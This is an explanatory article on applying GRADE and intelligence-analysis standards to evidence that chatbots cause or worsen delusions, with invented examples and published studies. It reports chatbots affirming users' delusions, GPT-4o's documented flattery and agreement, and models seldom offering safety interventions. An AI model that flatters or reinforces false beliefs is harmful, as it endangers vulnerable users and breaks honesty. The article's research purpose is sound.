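# How to grade mixed-quality evidence when judging whether an AI model causes harm

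## What it means to say that a model caused harm

Safety teams and regulators often have to judge whether an AI model harms its users, usually from a mixture of good, poor and self-interested evidence. Delusions, which are false beliefs that a person keeps despite evidence against them, are a prominent example. In recent years journalists, clinicians and plaintiffs have described people who developed delusions over weeks or months of conversation with a chatbot. Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *An Echo Chamber of One*, find three recurring themes in these accounts: a spiritual awakening or mission, a belief that the AI is conscious or godlike, and a romance that the user thinks the chatbot returns. These cases are popularly called "AI psychosis", but "AI-associated delusions" is more careful because it covers delusions that arise or worsen during heavy chatbot use and leaves the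 cause open. A regulator needs to know whether prolonged conversation with a chatbot brings on or worsens delusions in some users.

Four kinds of evidence bear on whether a model caused harm. Researchers run trials that assign people to chatbots at random, because this is the cleanest way to isolate an effect. Clinicians publish case reports on single patients to alert colleagues to something they may soon see themselves. Users and bereaved families file lawsuits to win damages or force a change in the product. AI companies publish figures and test results about their own models, in part to show customers and regulators that they are dealing with the problem. The most direct trial would expose people prone to delusions to different chatbot behaviour and see who got worse. Nobody has run this trial, and probably nobody will. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) reject it as unethical in *The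 Dynamics of Delusion*.

Medicine and intelligence analysis have both dealt with mixed evidence for decades, and both have written methods for doing so. In medicine, systematic reviewers and guideline developers use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate how certain a body of evidence is, from high to very low. *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, 2025) describes the method's core task as summarising the evidence that compares one care option with another and making recommendations for individual patients. *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, ODNI, 2015) is the text of Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which sets the standards for written analysis in US intelligence agencies. It tells analysts to explain both how likely an event is and how much confidence they have in the basis for that judgement. According to the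 National Intelligence University (NIU), Congress demanded better caveats after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, and the first version of the directive followed in 2007.

### Four claims that often pass for one

Someone who says that a chatbot "causes delusions" may mean that the model produces dangerous replies, that it contributed to one person's harm, that it raises the rate of harm among its users, or that it does more harm than good overall. Any of the first three claims can be true while the next one is false.

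An invented chatbot, Wren, has a million users. Testers pose as a man who thinks his neighbours send him coded signals with their porch light, and in 30 of 100 conversations Wren's replies affirm that the signals are real. Those replies are dangerous, but Wren may still have harmed nobody if the few real users who received one laughed and closed the chat.

Now suppose that one user, Ben, did not laugh. He had a passing suspicion that he would otherwise have shrugged off, but Wren's replies reinforced it night after night until it became a delusion. Wren contributed to Ben's harm. Yet delusions may be no more common among Wren's users than they would have been without it, because its replies also persuaded another user in the same early state to see a doctor in time to prevent a delusion.

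Suppose next that 330 of the million users develop a delusion over a year, where 300 would have done so without Wren. The rate of harm has risen by 30 in a million. Wren may still do more good than harm if its replies also prompted several hundred people to go to hospital with heart attacks they had mistaken for indigestion. That comparison requires a value judgement as well as a count, because somebody has to decide how many delusions are as bad as one heart attack.

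The claim about Ben concerns individual cause, which lawyers call specific causation. The claim about the 330 concerns a population effect, or general causation. If Wren prevented no cases and added 30 to the 300 that would have occurred anyway, it caused the delusions of about one in eleven of the 330 people, but the totals don't show which people. (If Wren also prevented some cases, it must have caused more than 30.) So a chatbot can have a real population effect even if most of the people who fell ill while using it would have fallen ill anyway.

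Much of the public argument fails to keep these claims separate. Au Yeung and colleagues summarise a test in which simulated users with growing delusions talked to a range of models. Every model reinforced the delusions to some degree, and the models offered a safety intervention in only about 40% of the turns that called for one. This is good evidence that those models gave dangerous replies, but it cannot show that anyone came to harm, because no real person took part. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, denied individual cause when it answered a lawsuit over a 16-year-old's suicide. It said the death was "not caused" by the chatbot, according to Stephen, a commentator for Irish Tech News, who cites a Guardian report of November 2025. Even if OpenAI is right about this boy, ChatGPT could still raise the rate of suicide. It could also have caused his death without raising the overall rate.

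### What would have happened otherwise

A chatbot is a cause of a person's delusion if, without the chatbot but with everything else the same, the delusion would not have occurred, or would have come later or been milder. This is hard to establish for an individual because nobody can observe what would have happened to a user without the chatbot. For a group, the chatbot's effect is the number of users who develop delusions minus the number who would have developed them without it. In Wren's case, that is 330 minus 300. Researchers can count the first number, but they have to estimate the second from similar people who did not use the chatbot. Nearly all the difficulty lies in finding people who are similar enough.

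In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) treat it as an open question whether AI triggered a psychosis, amplified it or was merely incorporated into one that was already developing. We can distinguish these by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the chatbot. The chatbot triggered the episode if it would not otherwise have occurred, and amplified it if it would otherwise have been milder. If the illness would have run the same course with delusions about a different subject, the chatbot was merely incorporated and caused only the delusion's content. Mehta and colleagues note that radio and television also shaped what people had delusions about without necessarily causing the delusions. Augustin and colleagues conclude that no reported case has yet established causation.

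The same comparison applies to single replies. Mehta and colleagues point out that a transcript in which a chatbot applauds a delusion does not show that the delusion grew stronger than it would have after a different reply, and the obvious alternative, contradicting the person, often fails too. It is therefore a serious possibility that these delusions would have developed in much the same way whatever the chatbot replied, and a collection of alarming transcripts cannot rule it out.

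Confounding is one of three problems that commonly spoil the comparison. It occurs when a third factor drives both the chatbot use and the harm. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, retell the case of a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe, during long chatbot sessions, that she could communicate with her dead brother. She was also short of sleep and taking a prescription stimulant. A stimulant can keep someone awake and using a chatbot late at night, and it can also provoke psychosis on its own. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes another case involving a drug.

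Lost sleep can be a confounder or a means by which a chatbot causes harm. It is a confounder when a person who already sleeps badly passes the night with a chatbot. But a chatbot is available at any hour, so using it can also cause the lost sleep. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* lists disturbed sleep among the risk factors for psychosis that chatbot use may increase. If chatbot use does cause harm this way, a researcher who adjusts for sleep will remove part of the effect under study. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), a survey that gathered 185 reports of harm, found lost sleep in 15.7% of them and earlier mental illness in 32.4%. The mental illness came before the chatbot use by definition, but we can't tell from the percentage whether the lost sleep did.

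Reverse causation is a different problem, in which becoming ill leads people to use the chatbot more. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist in training at the University of California San Francisco, describes a patient with bipolar disorder who takes a lot of showers when a manic episode is starting. The showers are an early sign of the mania, not a cause, and a burst of chatbot use could be the same sort of sign. The scoping review gives a reason to take this possibility seriously, since people in a first episode of psychosis often type their suspicions into a search engine early on, and chatbots can now take the search engine's place.

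Hospital records are as consistent with early psychosis leading people to chatbots as with chatbots making psychosis worse. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) identified 28 patients whose notes described chatbot use that made their psychosis worse. Seventeen of them were in a first episode, compared with 3 of 17 patients with a psychotic disorder whose chatbot use was harmless. Bergson and colleagues suggest that early psychosis makes people especially vulnerable to chatbots, but it may also make them especially likely to turn to one. Both can be true. Olisaeloka and colleagues observe that early symptoms may drive heavy use, which may then deepen the symptoms. In that case the chatbot is still a cause, but a simple comparison of heavy and light users would overstate its effect.

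Judging whether a model caused harm also requires the base rate, which is how often the harm occurs in comparable people who were never exposed. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Au Yeung and colleagues calculate that this is roughly 560,000 of 800 million people, and they add that nobody outside the company has validated the estimate. Even an accurate estimate would be weak evidence that ChatGPT caused these signs, because many of its users would fall ill in any month without it. The estimate needs to be compared with the share of similar non-users who show the same signs in a week, and OpenAI's figure comes with no such comparison.

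Bergson and colleagues also report a percentage, 0.013%, which they get by dividing their 28 cases by about 216,000 patients in mental health care. This isn't a base rate either, because it includes patients whether or not they used chatbots. They write that it converges with OpenAI's figure, which seems generous, since one number comes from clinicians' notes over more than three years and the other from a single week of chats. Nobody has counted the people who talk to chatbots for hours a day and stay well. Augustin and colleagues and Au Yeung and colleagues both point out this gap, and both add that the cases that come to light are the dramatic ones.

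### A question that evidence can answer

The question "Do chatbots cause delusions?" is too vague to answer. Under Guyatt's guidance for GRADE, researchers specify the population, intervention, comparison and outcome before they look at any evidence. For a chatbot, the intervention has to include the model version and the amount of use, and researchers also need to specify the time period.

Whether a model causes harm may depend on who uses it. Sarma thinks a chatbot is unlikely to set off psychosis in someone with no underlying vulnerability, but isn't certain. If that is right, the average effect across all adults could be close to zero even while a small group suffers badly. The question should therefore cover people with and without earlier mental illness, and a good study would report results for the two groups separately.

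The version matters because models behave differently. Of the 28 cases that Bergson and colleagues found, 24 entered the records after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. GPT-4o has a documented tendency to flatter and agree. The cases cluster in the months after its release, which make up only a little over half of the period searched, but chatbot use was growing at the same time. Bergson and colleagues also cite simulations in which GPT-4o did particularly badly in long conversations. A later model, GPT-5.2 Instant, was more likely to challenge a delusional premise in those simulations, so an answer about one of these models does not carry over to the other.

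A clinician's finding is better evidence of the outcome than a suspicious message. OpenAI counted "possible signs", and Mehta and colleagues used software to label each message in which a user appeared to endorse something impossible or wildly implausible. Both measures are useful, but neither is a diagnosis.

The length of the period studied can by itself change whether a model is judged to have caused harm. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe a man who became convinced within three weeks that he had invented a groundbreaking formula. In the survey of 185 reports, the median length of chatbot use was 12 months among the 64 people for whom it was known. Sarma also raises the possibility that a chatbot brings forward an episode that would have happened anyway. In that case, a three-month study would find extra cases among users, a five-year study might find none, and both would be correct.

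The remaining element is the comparator, which is what the person would otherwise have used or done. Here are three comparators for Wren, whose users develop 330 delusions per million in a year. All the numbers are invented.

| Comparator | Delusions per million in a year | Effect of Wren |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no chatbot use | 300 | 30 more |
| A search engine, for the same questions | 330 | No difference |
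| A safer model | 280 | 50 more |

In this example, the search engine does as badly as Wren because a frightened person can find a web page to confirm almost any suspicion. The safer model does better than no chatbot because its replies steer some people towards help. The right comparator depends on the decision. A doctor advising a patient to stop using Wren needs the first row, which shows what happens with no chatbot. A regulator considering a ban has to ask where the users would go, which may well be the search engine in the second row. A company that could ship either of two models, or a court asking whether a better design was available, needs the safer model in the third row. Two experts can disagree about whether Wren is harmful simply because they are using different comparators.

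The worry about delusions is about prolonged conversation itself, so the natural comparison is with little or no chatbot use. The full question is whether an hour or more a day of conversation with a chatbot of GPT-4o's generation, compared with little or no chatbot use, increases the number of adults who develop a delusion, or a clear worsening of an existing one, within twelve months. The question covers adults with or without earlier mental illness, and a clinician must confirm the delusion or worsening. Another analyst could reasonably choose a different number of hours or months. The question must be asked again for a newer model.

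## How GRADE rates the certainty of a body of evidence

Reviewers first choose a question, such as whether using a chatbot for an hour or more a day increases delusions. They then gather every study that bears on it and rate the certainty of the evidence as a whole. The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* defines certainty as how sure one can be that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a range. The working group began in 2000, and more than 120 organisations now use or endorse its method. Its guidance has spread over many articles, some out of date, so in 2025 Gordon Guyatt, who helped to develop GRADE, and other methodologists published a shorter version, Core GRADE, in seven BMJ papers. Core GRADE follows the same steps, though the working group has not formally endorsed it.

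GRADE has four levels of certainty. Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 2*, give standard wording for each level. For a finding about delusions it would look like this:

| Certainty | Wording |
|---|---|
| High | Heavy chatbot use increases delusions |
| Moderate | Heavy chatbot use likely increases delusions |
| Low | Heavy chatbot use may increase delusions |
| Very low | We are very uncertain whether heavy chatbot use increases delusions |

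"Likely" and "may" stand for levels of certainty here, and the wording attaches no percentage to either.

Reviewers rate each outcome separately, because the same studies can be strong on one outcome and weak on another. *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024), a chapter of the handbook for reviewers at the research organisation Cochrane, gives the example of compression stockings on long flights. Trials provide high certainty that the stockings prevent symptomless blood clots in deep veins, but only low certainty that they reduce swelling, because nobody had validated the swelling score and the people scoring knew who had worn stockings. Similarly, evidence about a chatbot could deserve a moderate rating for loneliness and a very low one for delusions.

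### Choosing a threshold

Reviewers next choose which of Core GRADE's two thresholds the true effect has to pass. The first is no effect, which suits reviewers who only want to know whether a harm exists. The second is the smallest difference that patients would consider important, which is more useful to someone who has to act on the result. Whether a difference is important depends on the absolute number of extra cases. A chatbot that doubles the risk of delusions adds one case per 1,000 users if the original risk was 1 in 1,000, and 100 cases per 1,000 if it was 100 in 1,000.

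The choice of threshold can change the rating. Guyatt and colleagues describe a set of trials in which corticosteroids prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 patients with pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval, the range where the true effect plausibly lies, ran from 6 to 52 deaths prevented. The whole range is above zero, so the trials are precise enough to show that the drugs save lives. They are still precise enough if the smallest difference that matters is five deaths per 1,000, but not if it is ten, because the true effect could be as small as six. For delusions, the threshold depends on how bad a delusion is judged to be, and Guyatt and colleagues want that judgement to reflect the values of patients or the public.

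The threshold matters just as much when someone claims a product is safe. If the best estimate is close to zero, reviewers rate their certainty that there is little or no effect and check whether the confidence interval includes an important harm. A small trial that finds no statistically significant difference between users and non-users may therefore provide very little certainty that a chatbot is safe.

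### Where the rating starts

Randomised trials start at high certainty and non-randomised studies start at low. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Core GRADE 4* that this is because, without randomisation, some confounding may remain even after statistical adjustment. A study that follows heavy and light chatbot users therefore starts at low even if the researchers adjust for age and past illness.

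A case series, which describes only people who had the exposure, also starts at low, but it almost always drops to very low because it has no comparison group. Guyatt and colleagues make an exception for harms that practically never occur without the exposure. In a study of more than 97,000 people who had an outpatient colonoscopy, 0.85 per 1,000 were hospitalized with a perforated bowel within 30 days. Bowels hardly ever perforate spontaneously in any given month, so this figure is high-certainty evidence of harm even without a comparison group. Delusions don't qualify, because people developed them long before chatbots existed.

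Some reviewers instead start non-randomised studies at high certainty and judge them with ROBINS-I, a tool that covers seven sources of bias, including confounding. According to *GRADE Guidelines*, ROBINS-I has the advantage of putting trials and other studies on a common scale for risk of bias. Schünemann and colleagues accept starting at high, but they expect reviewers to take off two levels for the lack of randomisation, so the studies generally still end up at low. They know of very few cases where a smaller deduction is appropriate.

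Both conventions are in use. *Effectiveness of outpatient financing reform from health savings accounts to pooling scheme*, a review of health insurance in China, used ROBINS-I and started the rating at high. *Intraoperative neurophysiological monitoring versus no monitoring in intradural extramedullary tumor surgery* also used ROBINS-I but started at low. Reviewers who start at low should not rate down again for the same confounding, because that would count it twice. Guyatt and colleagues keep the low start and doubt that ROBINS-I suits a simplified system, because teams often apply its first version incorrectly.

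### Five reasons for rating down

Reviewers usually lower the evidence from its starting level by one level for each serious problem and by two for each very serious one. The lowest possible rating is "very low".

Risk of bias is the risk that flaws in a study's design or conduct pushed its result away from the truth. In trials, common flaws include letting recruiters foresee which group the next person will join, letting assessors know who received what, and losing track of participants. Reviewers begin by classing each study as low or high risk. They have no agreed threshold for how many flaws make a study high risk. Guyatt and colleagues cite one review that required a single flaw and another that required three.

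Reviewers then pool the results into a weighted average, in which more precise studies count for more, and check how much of the weight comes from high-risk studies. If it is more than roughly 55% to 65%, they rate down. Otherwise, they compare the high-risk and low-risk results. They keep all the studies if the results agree and rely on the low-risk studies if the results differ substantially, leaving the rating alone in both cases. For example, corticosteroids for pneumonia shortened hospital stays by 4.4 days in high-risk trials but by only 1.0 day in low-risk trials, so the reviewers used only the low-risk trials. Reviewers also don't rate down if the bias would have made the effect look smaller than it is. In a chatbot trial, participants always know whether they are using the chatbot, so a diagnosis by a clinician who doesn't know is less open to bias than the participants' own reports.

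Inconsistency is unexplained variation in results between studies. *Core GRADE 3* (Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues, 2025) recommends plotting the results and checking how far apart the estimates are, how much their confidence intervals overlap, and whether the estimates fall on the same side of the threshold. Reviewers rate down certainty when the estimates are far apart, the intervals barely overlap, and a substantial share of studies falls on each side.

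Many reviewers also report a statistic called I², the percentage of the variation between results that comes from real differences and not from chance. Guyatt and colleagues warn that I² can be misleadingly high when the studies have narrow confidence intervals. In their example of 13 trials of painkilling injections after knee replacement, I² was about 95%, which suggests enormous inconsistency, yet 12 of the trials found less pain with the injections. Reviewers would have no reason to rate down the evidence that the injections relieve pain at all, but they would have a reason if the question were whether the relief is at least 10 points on a 100-point scale, because eight trials reached that mark and five did not. Inconsistency is seldom serious when I² is below 30%, but Guyatt and colleagues decline to give firm rules for higher values.

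Reviewers do not rate down for variation they can explain. To avoid reading patterns into noise, they should propose only a few explanations, ideally no more than three. Before they see the results, they should state these explanations and predict which group will show the larger effect. If chatbot trials disagree because some tested a flattering model and others a blunter one, reviewers who predicted this can rate the evidence on each kind of model separately.

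Indirectness means that the available studies differ from the question in their population, intervention, comparator or outcome. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) proposes judging a difference by how likely it is to change the effect substantially. Differences in participants' age or sex seldom do, but a change in what doctors are treating can matter much more. For example, trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that certain antibody drugs reduced deaths from covid-19, but laboratory tests later found that the drugs were much worse at neutralising the omicron variant. A guideline panel then treated the trials as very indirect evidence and recommended strongly against the drugs.

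The comparator can also cause problems. Of 49 trials in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, seven began enrolling patients for a control treatment after an earlier trial had shown that another treatment was better, and drug companies were the main funders of all seven. Outcomes cause the most problems. Researchers often measure a surrogate, such as calcium levels in the blood, instead of the outcome patients care about, such as broken bones, and a poor surrogate can lower the certainty rating by two levels. A result on a retired chatbot is indirect evidence about its successor, just as the antibody trials were indirect evidence about omicron.

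Imprecision is uncertainty due to chance when studies include too few people or too few cases. Reviewers rate down if the confidence interval crosses the threshold, and usually take off two levels if it includes both an important benefit and an important harm. In trials of a reduced dose of corticosteroids for vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, the lower dose led to 21 fewer deaths per 1,000, but the interval ran from 60 fewer to 36 more. Guyatt and colleagues take off two levels here. They suggest choosing the wording that summarizes the result more honestly, and saying the lower dose "likely" reduces deaths seems too strong.

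The choice between taking off one level and two is partly subjective. In Clarity Research's *Core GRADE Frequently Asked Questions*, Guyatt considers two large trials in which a treatment reduced the risk of death by 12%, with an interval from a 25% reduction to a 13% increase. Guyatt would take off two levels to avoid saying that a treatment "probably" helps when it could well do harm. But if the evidence had already lost a level for another reason, Guyatt would consider taking off only one, so that the final rating matched an overall impression of the evidence. People who agree about each problem can therefore still disagree about the final rating, because it isn't a simple sum of deductions.

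An interval that clears the threshold can still mislead if the effect is surprisingly large, because later trials often fail to repeat such results. When an intervention seems to cut a risk by more than about 30% or 40%, reviewers rate the evidence down if it includes fewer participants than a single well-planned trial would need. Delusions are rare enough to make even a big chatbot trial imprecise. At the rates in the Wren example, a year-long trial with 10,000 people in each group would record about three cases per group on average.

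Publication bias arises when researchers, journals or funders leave studies unpublished because of their results. Guyatt and colleagues cite an investigation of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency judged 38 positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 it judged negative or questionable, 22 were not published and 11 were published as if they were positive. As a result, almost all of the published trials seemed to favour the drugs.

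If there are at least ten studies, reviewers can plot each study's result against its precision and look for a gap where small, unfavourable studies should be. With fewer studies, they rely more on circumstances such as the studies' size and funding. Guyatt and colleagues tell reviewers to consider rating down the certainty of the evidence whenever the studies are all small and industry sponsored most or all of them, even if nobody knows of a missing study. Their example is 11 trials of flavonoids, a plant extract, for haemorrhoids. The trials found large benefits, but the biggest had only 234 participants and all were industry sponsored. A few small, favourable studies that an AI company has run on its own model should raise the same suspicion that unfavourable results are missing.

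### Reasons for rating up

Non-randomised studies can rise above low certainty if they have no serious flaws and show a large effect. Reviewers measure the effect by the risk ratio, the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among unexposed people. They consider adding one level if the ratio is above 2 or below 0.5, and two levels if it is above 5 or below 0.2. Confounding can fairly easily produce a ratio of 1.3, but only an unusually strong confounder can produce a ratio of 5. Studies found that the odds of sudden infant death were about 4.5 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs, and Guyatt and colleagues would add one level for this.

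The rule gives no extra level for small effects, even real ones. Wren's risk ratio is 330 divided by 300, or 1.1. For the evidence to gain a level, Wren would have to cause more than 300 extra delusions per million users instead of 30. Even observational studies that included every Wren user would not gain a level for the size of the effect.

Reviewers can also rate up for a dose-response gradient, in which more of the exposure goes with more of the outcome. They should not do so if they suspect that the gradient is explained by something else that rises with the exposure. Several studies found that people who drank more coffee had more pancreatic cancer, but smoking explained the pattern, because heavier smokers also drank more coffee. A finding that delusions become more common with each extra hour of chatbot use would be open to the same objection, since people may use a chatbot more as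 they become ill.

Schünemann and colleagues also let reviewers rate up certainty if all the plausible confounding would have made the effect look smaller, but Core GRADE leaves this reason out. For example, suppose doctors had persuaded their most vulnerable patients to avoid chatbots, and chatbot users still developed more delusions than non-users. The users would have been less vulnerable on average, so the true effect is probably larger than it looks.

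### An invented example

A health agency wants advice about adults who have had a psychotic episode and now use Lark, an invented chatbot, for an hour or more a day. It wants to know whether more of them will relapse within a year if they carry on than if they cut down to almost nothing. Relapse here means a delusion that a clinician has confirmed. Three invented trials randomly assigned such people to carry on or cut down.

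| Trial | Relapses, carried on | Relapses, cut down | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 of 150 | 15 of 150 | 1.60 (0.87 to 2.93) |
| B | 14 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 1.40 (0.65 to 3.00) |
| C | 21 of 120 | 12 of 120 | 1.75 (0.90 to 3.39) |
| Pooled | 59 of 370 | 37 of 370 | 1.59 (1.08 to 2.34) |

A risk ratio of 1 means no effect. All three trials have intervals that include 1, but the pooled interval excludes it. Among people who cut down, 100 in 1,000 relapsed. At that rate, the pooled ratio means 59 more relapses per 1,000 people who carry on, with an interval from 8 to 134 more.

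After consulting patients, the agency decides that 20 extra relapses per 1,000 is the smallest important difference. The estimate of 59 is above this, so the reviewers rate their certainty that carrying on causes an important increase in relapses. The evidence comes from randomised trials, so their rating starts at high.

In trial C, the clinicians who diagnosed relapses knew which patients had carried on, so the reviewers class it as high risk of bias. They class A and B as low risk. Trial C has about 34% of the weight, too little to dominate, and its risk ratio of 1.75 is close to the combined 1.52 for A and B, so the reviewers keep all three trials and do not rate down the certainty.

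Inconsistency is no problem either. The three estimates amount to 60, 40 and 75 extra relapses per 1,000, all above the threshold. Their confidence intervals overlap almost completely, and I² is 0%.

However, the trials are imprecise. The true effect could be as small as 8 extra relapses per 1,000, below the threshold of 20, so the reviewers rate the certainty down to moderate. They take off only one level because the interval doesn't extend to a benefit. They would still have rated down if they had chosen no effect as the threshold, because cutting down reduced relapses by 37%, which is suspiciously large for trials with a total of 740 people. A trial designed to detect a rise from 10% to 12.5% would need about 5,000 people.

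Public bodies paid for all three trials, and a search of trial registers found no others, so the reviewers have no reason to suspect publication bias. Funding from Lark's maker would have worried them less than usual, because any trials the company withheld would be ones that showed harm, and including them would probably make Lark look worse.

The remaining domain is indirectness, on which two careful raters could differ. The trials tested Lark 1, but the company has replaced it with Lark 2, and the agency wants to know about the current version. If the agency had asked about Lark 1, both raters would have rated the certainty moderate. One rater expects Lark 2 to have a smaller effect because it challenges delusions much more often in simulated conversations. This rater rates down again to low and concludes that heavy use of Lark 2 *may* cause an important increase in relapses. The other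 rater thinks Lark 1 caused relapses mainly by keeping people awake and away from their friends, which Lark 2 would do just as much. This rater stays at moderate and concludes that heavy use *likely* causes an important increase. GRADE permits either judgment but requires both raters to write down their reasons, so the agency can see that they disagree about how Lark causes relapses and can commission a study of that.

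### From certainty to a recommendation

Neither rating is a recommendation about what the agency should do. *Guidance to Best Tools and Practices for Systematic Reviews* describes rating certainty and grading recommendations as separate processes within GRADE. A recommendation is either strong or conditional. Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 7*, reserve strong recommendations for cases where the good consequences of an option clearly outweigh the bad. When the balance is less clear, the recommendation is conditional.

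High certainty does not guarantee a strong recommendation. Even if much larger trials proved that continuing to use Lark causes 59 extra relapses per 1,000 people, about 840 in 1,000 who kept using it would still go a year without a relapse. Some patients may have few people to talk to and think the risk worth taking. A panel that gave weight to their view might make only a conditional recommendation that patients cut down, and leave each patient to decide with a doctor.

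Guyatt and colleagues generally make strong recommendations only when certainty is high or moderate, though they allow exceptions in special circumstances. The rater who rated the certainty low could still recommend that patients cut down, but the recommendation would usually be conditional.

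## How well GRADE's ratings predict, and what they leave out

A panel that makes strong recommendations when certainty is high and hesitates when it is low assumes that higher-rated findings are more likely to be right. Researchers rarely know a treatment's true effect, so they can test this assumption only indirectly, by checking how much estimates change as new trials come in. If the ratings work, high-rated estimates should seldom change much, while low-rated ones should change often.

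### A test on early evidence

*Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades* (Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans, 2015) was the first published test of this kind. It used the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's variant of GRADE, which has the same four levels but calls the lowest "insufficient".

The researchers began with 50 findings from Cochrane reviews, each based on more than eight randomised trials and each rated high. For each finding they pooled only the earliest trials, such as the first four or the first six, and wrote up what a reviewer would have known at that point. This produced 160 documents. Thirteen professional reviewers then rated the documents without knowing what the later trials had found. Two reviewers rated each document independently and settled any disagreement afterwards. In total, the reviewers rated 17 documents high, 68 moderate, 51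 low and 24 insufficient.

Gartlehner and colleagues counted an early estimate as stable if the full set of trials produced an effect of similar size and didn't change whether it was statistically significant. They tried three definitions of "similar". They had also asked 208 people who write or use systematic reviews how often they expected estimates at each GRADE level to stay stable.

Those experts expected at least 86% of the estimates rated high to stay stable, but only 71% to 76% did, depending on the definition of stable. They expected at most 33% of the estimates rated insufficient to stay stable, but 54% did even under the strictest definition. Only the moderate ratings matched expectations.

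Gartlehner and colleagues also calculated a C-index, which measures how well the ratings separate stable estimates from unstable ones. It is the share of stable-unstable pairs in which the stable estimate had the higher rating, with ties counted as half. Random ratings would score 0.5 and perfect ratings would score 1. The actual ratings scored between 0.56 and 0.58, barely better than chance. GRADE has only four levels, so many pairs tie, which lowers the score somewhat.

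The shortfall among the high ratings is uncertain because there were only 17 of them. The 71% is 12 documents and the 76% is 13. If two or three more estimates had been stable, the high ratings would have met the experts' expectations.

Gartlehner and colleagues' sampling method probably also made the low-rated estimates look more reliable than such estimates usually are. Every finding in the sample ended up with a high rating, which a finding seldom gets unless its trials broadly agree, so the early trials were likely to agree with the later ones. The sample left out questions on which later trials conflicted or were badly run, where an early estimate is least likely to hold up. *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades* concludes that many of the low ratings were too strict. That may be true of treatments that several good trials go on to confirm, but nobody knows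 in advance which treatments those are.

### How often raters agree

The two reviewers of each document often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical ratings (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 0.68). Roughly speaking, a little over half of the variation in ratings came from differences in the evidence and the rest from differences between the reviewers. Agreement could well be lower in ordinary work, because here both reviewers received the same pooled results and judgements about each trial's risk of bias. But six of the 13 reviewers had used GRADE for no more than five reviews, so inexperience may explain part of the disagreement.

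Other tests have had similar results. In *Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development, and Evaluation and Confidence in Network Meta-Analysis* (2025), Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues had 13 assessors rate analyses that compare many treatments at once. Agreement ranged from 0.49 to 0.70, and the median time per analysis ranged from under three hours to eight hours. *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence* (2013), whose authors include Guyatt and Schünemann, reports a more favourable result. Its raters completed two training exercises first, which may have helped.

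Raters disagree more about some reasons for rating down than about others. Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues measured how far two raters agreed beyond chance in *Applying the GRADE tool in systematic reviews*. On one review, agreement was 0.84 for inconsistency but only 0.18 for imprecision, the problem most likely to affect evidence about a rare harm.

Experts also disagree about finished ratings. In 2024 Mattos and colleagues criticized another team's GRADE ratings as too permissive, and Crotty, Gartlehner and Viswanathan (2024) replied for that team in *Response to commentary by Mattos et al. (2024)*. Gartlehner, who had found low ratings too strict in 2015, now faced the opposite criticism. An agency that wants the evidence on a chatbot rated should therefore get two ratings, from people who haven't spoken to each other, and read the reasons for any difference.

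### What happened when reviewers updated 150 reviews

*High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy* (2024) avoids the main weakness of the earlier test because it includes reviews regardless of their final rating. The researchers compared the main result of each of 150 Cochrane reviews before and after an update between 2016 and 2021 that added new data.

| Original rating | Reviews | Same direction and significance after the update |
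|---|---|---|
| High | 29 | 27 (93%) |
| Moderate | 45 | 34 (75.6%) |
| Low | 48 | 31 (64.6%) |
| Very low | 28 | 21 (75.0%) |

High-rated results were clearly more stable than the rest. The result held in 93% of high-rated reviews, compared with 71% of all the others together, and the typical high-rated estimate changed by a factor of only 1.06. But the three lower levels are hardly distinguishable. Results rated very low held as often as those rated moderate, and typical estimates at the three levels changed by factors of 1.12 to 1.33, in no clear order. The numbers are small, so the comparison could have missed a modest difference between moderate and very low, but probably not a large one.

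The number of serious limitations in the evidence was a better guide than the rating to whether results would hold. Results held in 93.2% of reviews with no serious limitations, 74.5% with one, 68.2% with two and 61.5% with three. The reasons for a low rating may therefore be more informative than the rating itself.

A result can fail this test without having been wrong. Suppose early trials find 20% fewer deaths, with a confidence interval that just includes zero. New trials find the same 20%, and the interval narrows until it excludes zero. The estimate is the same, but the result is now statistically significant, so it counts as a change. This rarely happens to high-rated evidence, which is usually precise already.

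A result can also pass the test and be wrong. If every trial of a chatbot recruits healthy students, the results may agree for years without showing how the chatbot affects people prone to psychosis. A result that wasn't significant before or after the update also counts as unchanged, so the 75% for very low ratings does not mean that three quarters of those effects were real.

*High quality (certainty) evidence changes less often than low‐quality evidence* (Djulbegovic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) examined how GRADE ratings changed in 207 updated reviews. The odds of evidence moving from the lower two levels to the upper two were about twice the odds of it moving the other way. The size of the effect did not shift systematically when the rating changed, but this finding is weak because only 16 of the reviews moved down and the confidence interval for them was very wide. Djulbegovic and colleagues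 offer a plausible explanation for it. Some defects tend to exaggerate an effect, as when patients and doctors know who is getting the treatment, while a small sample can push an estimate either way. GRADE combines these defects into one label, so the label doesn't show which way the estimate is likely to be wrong.

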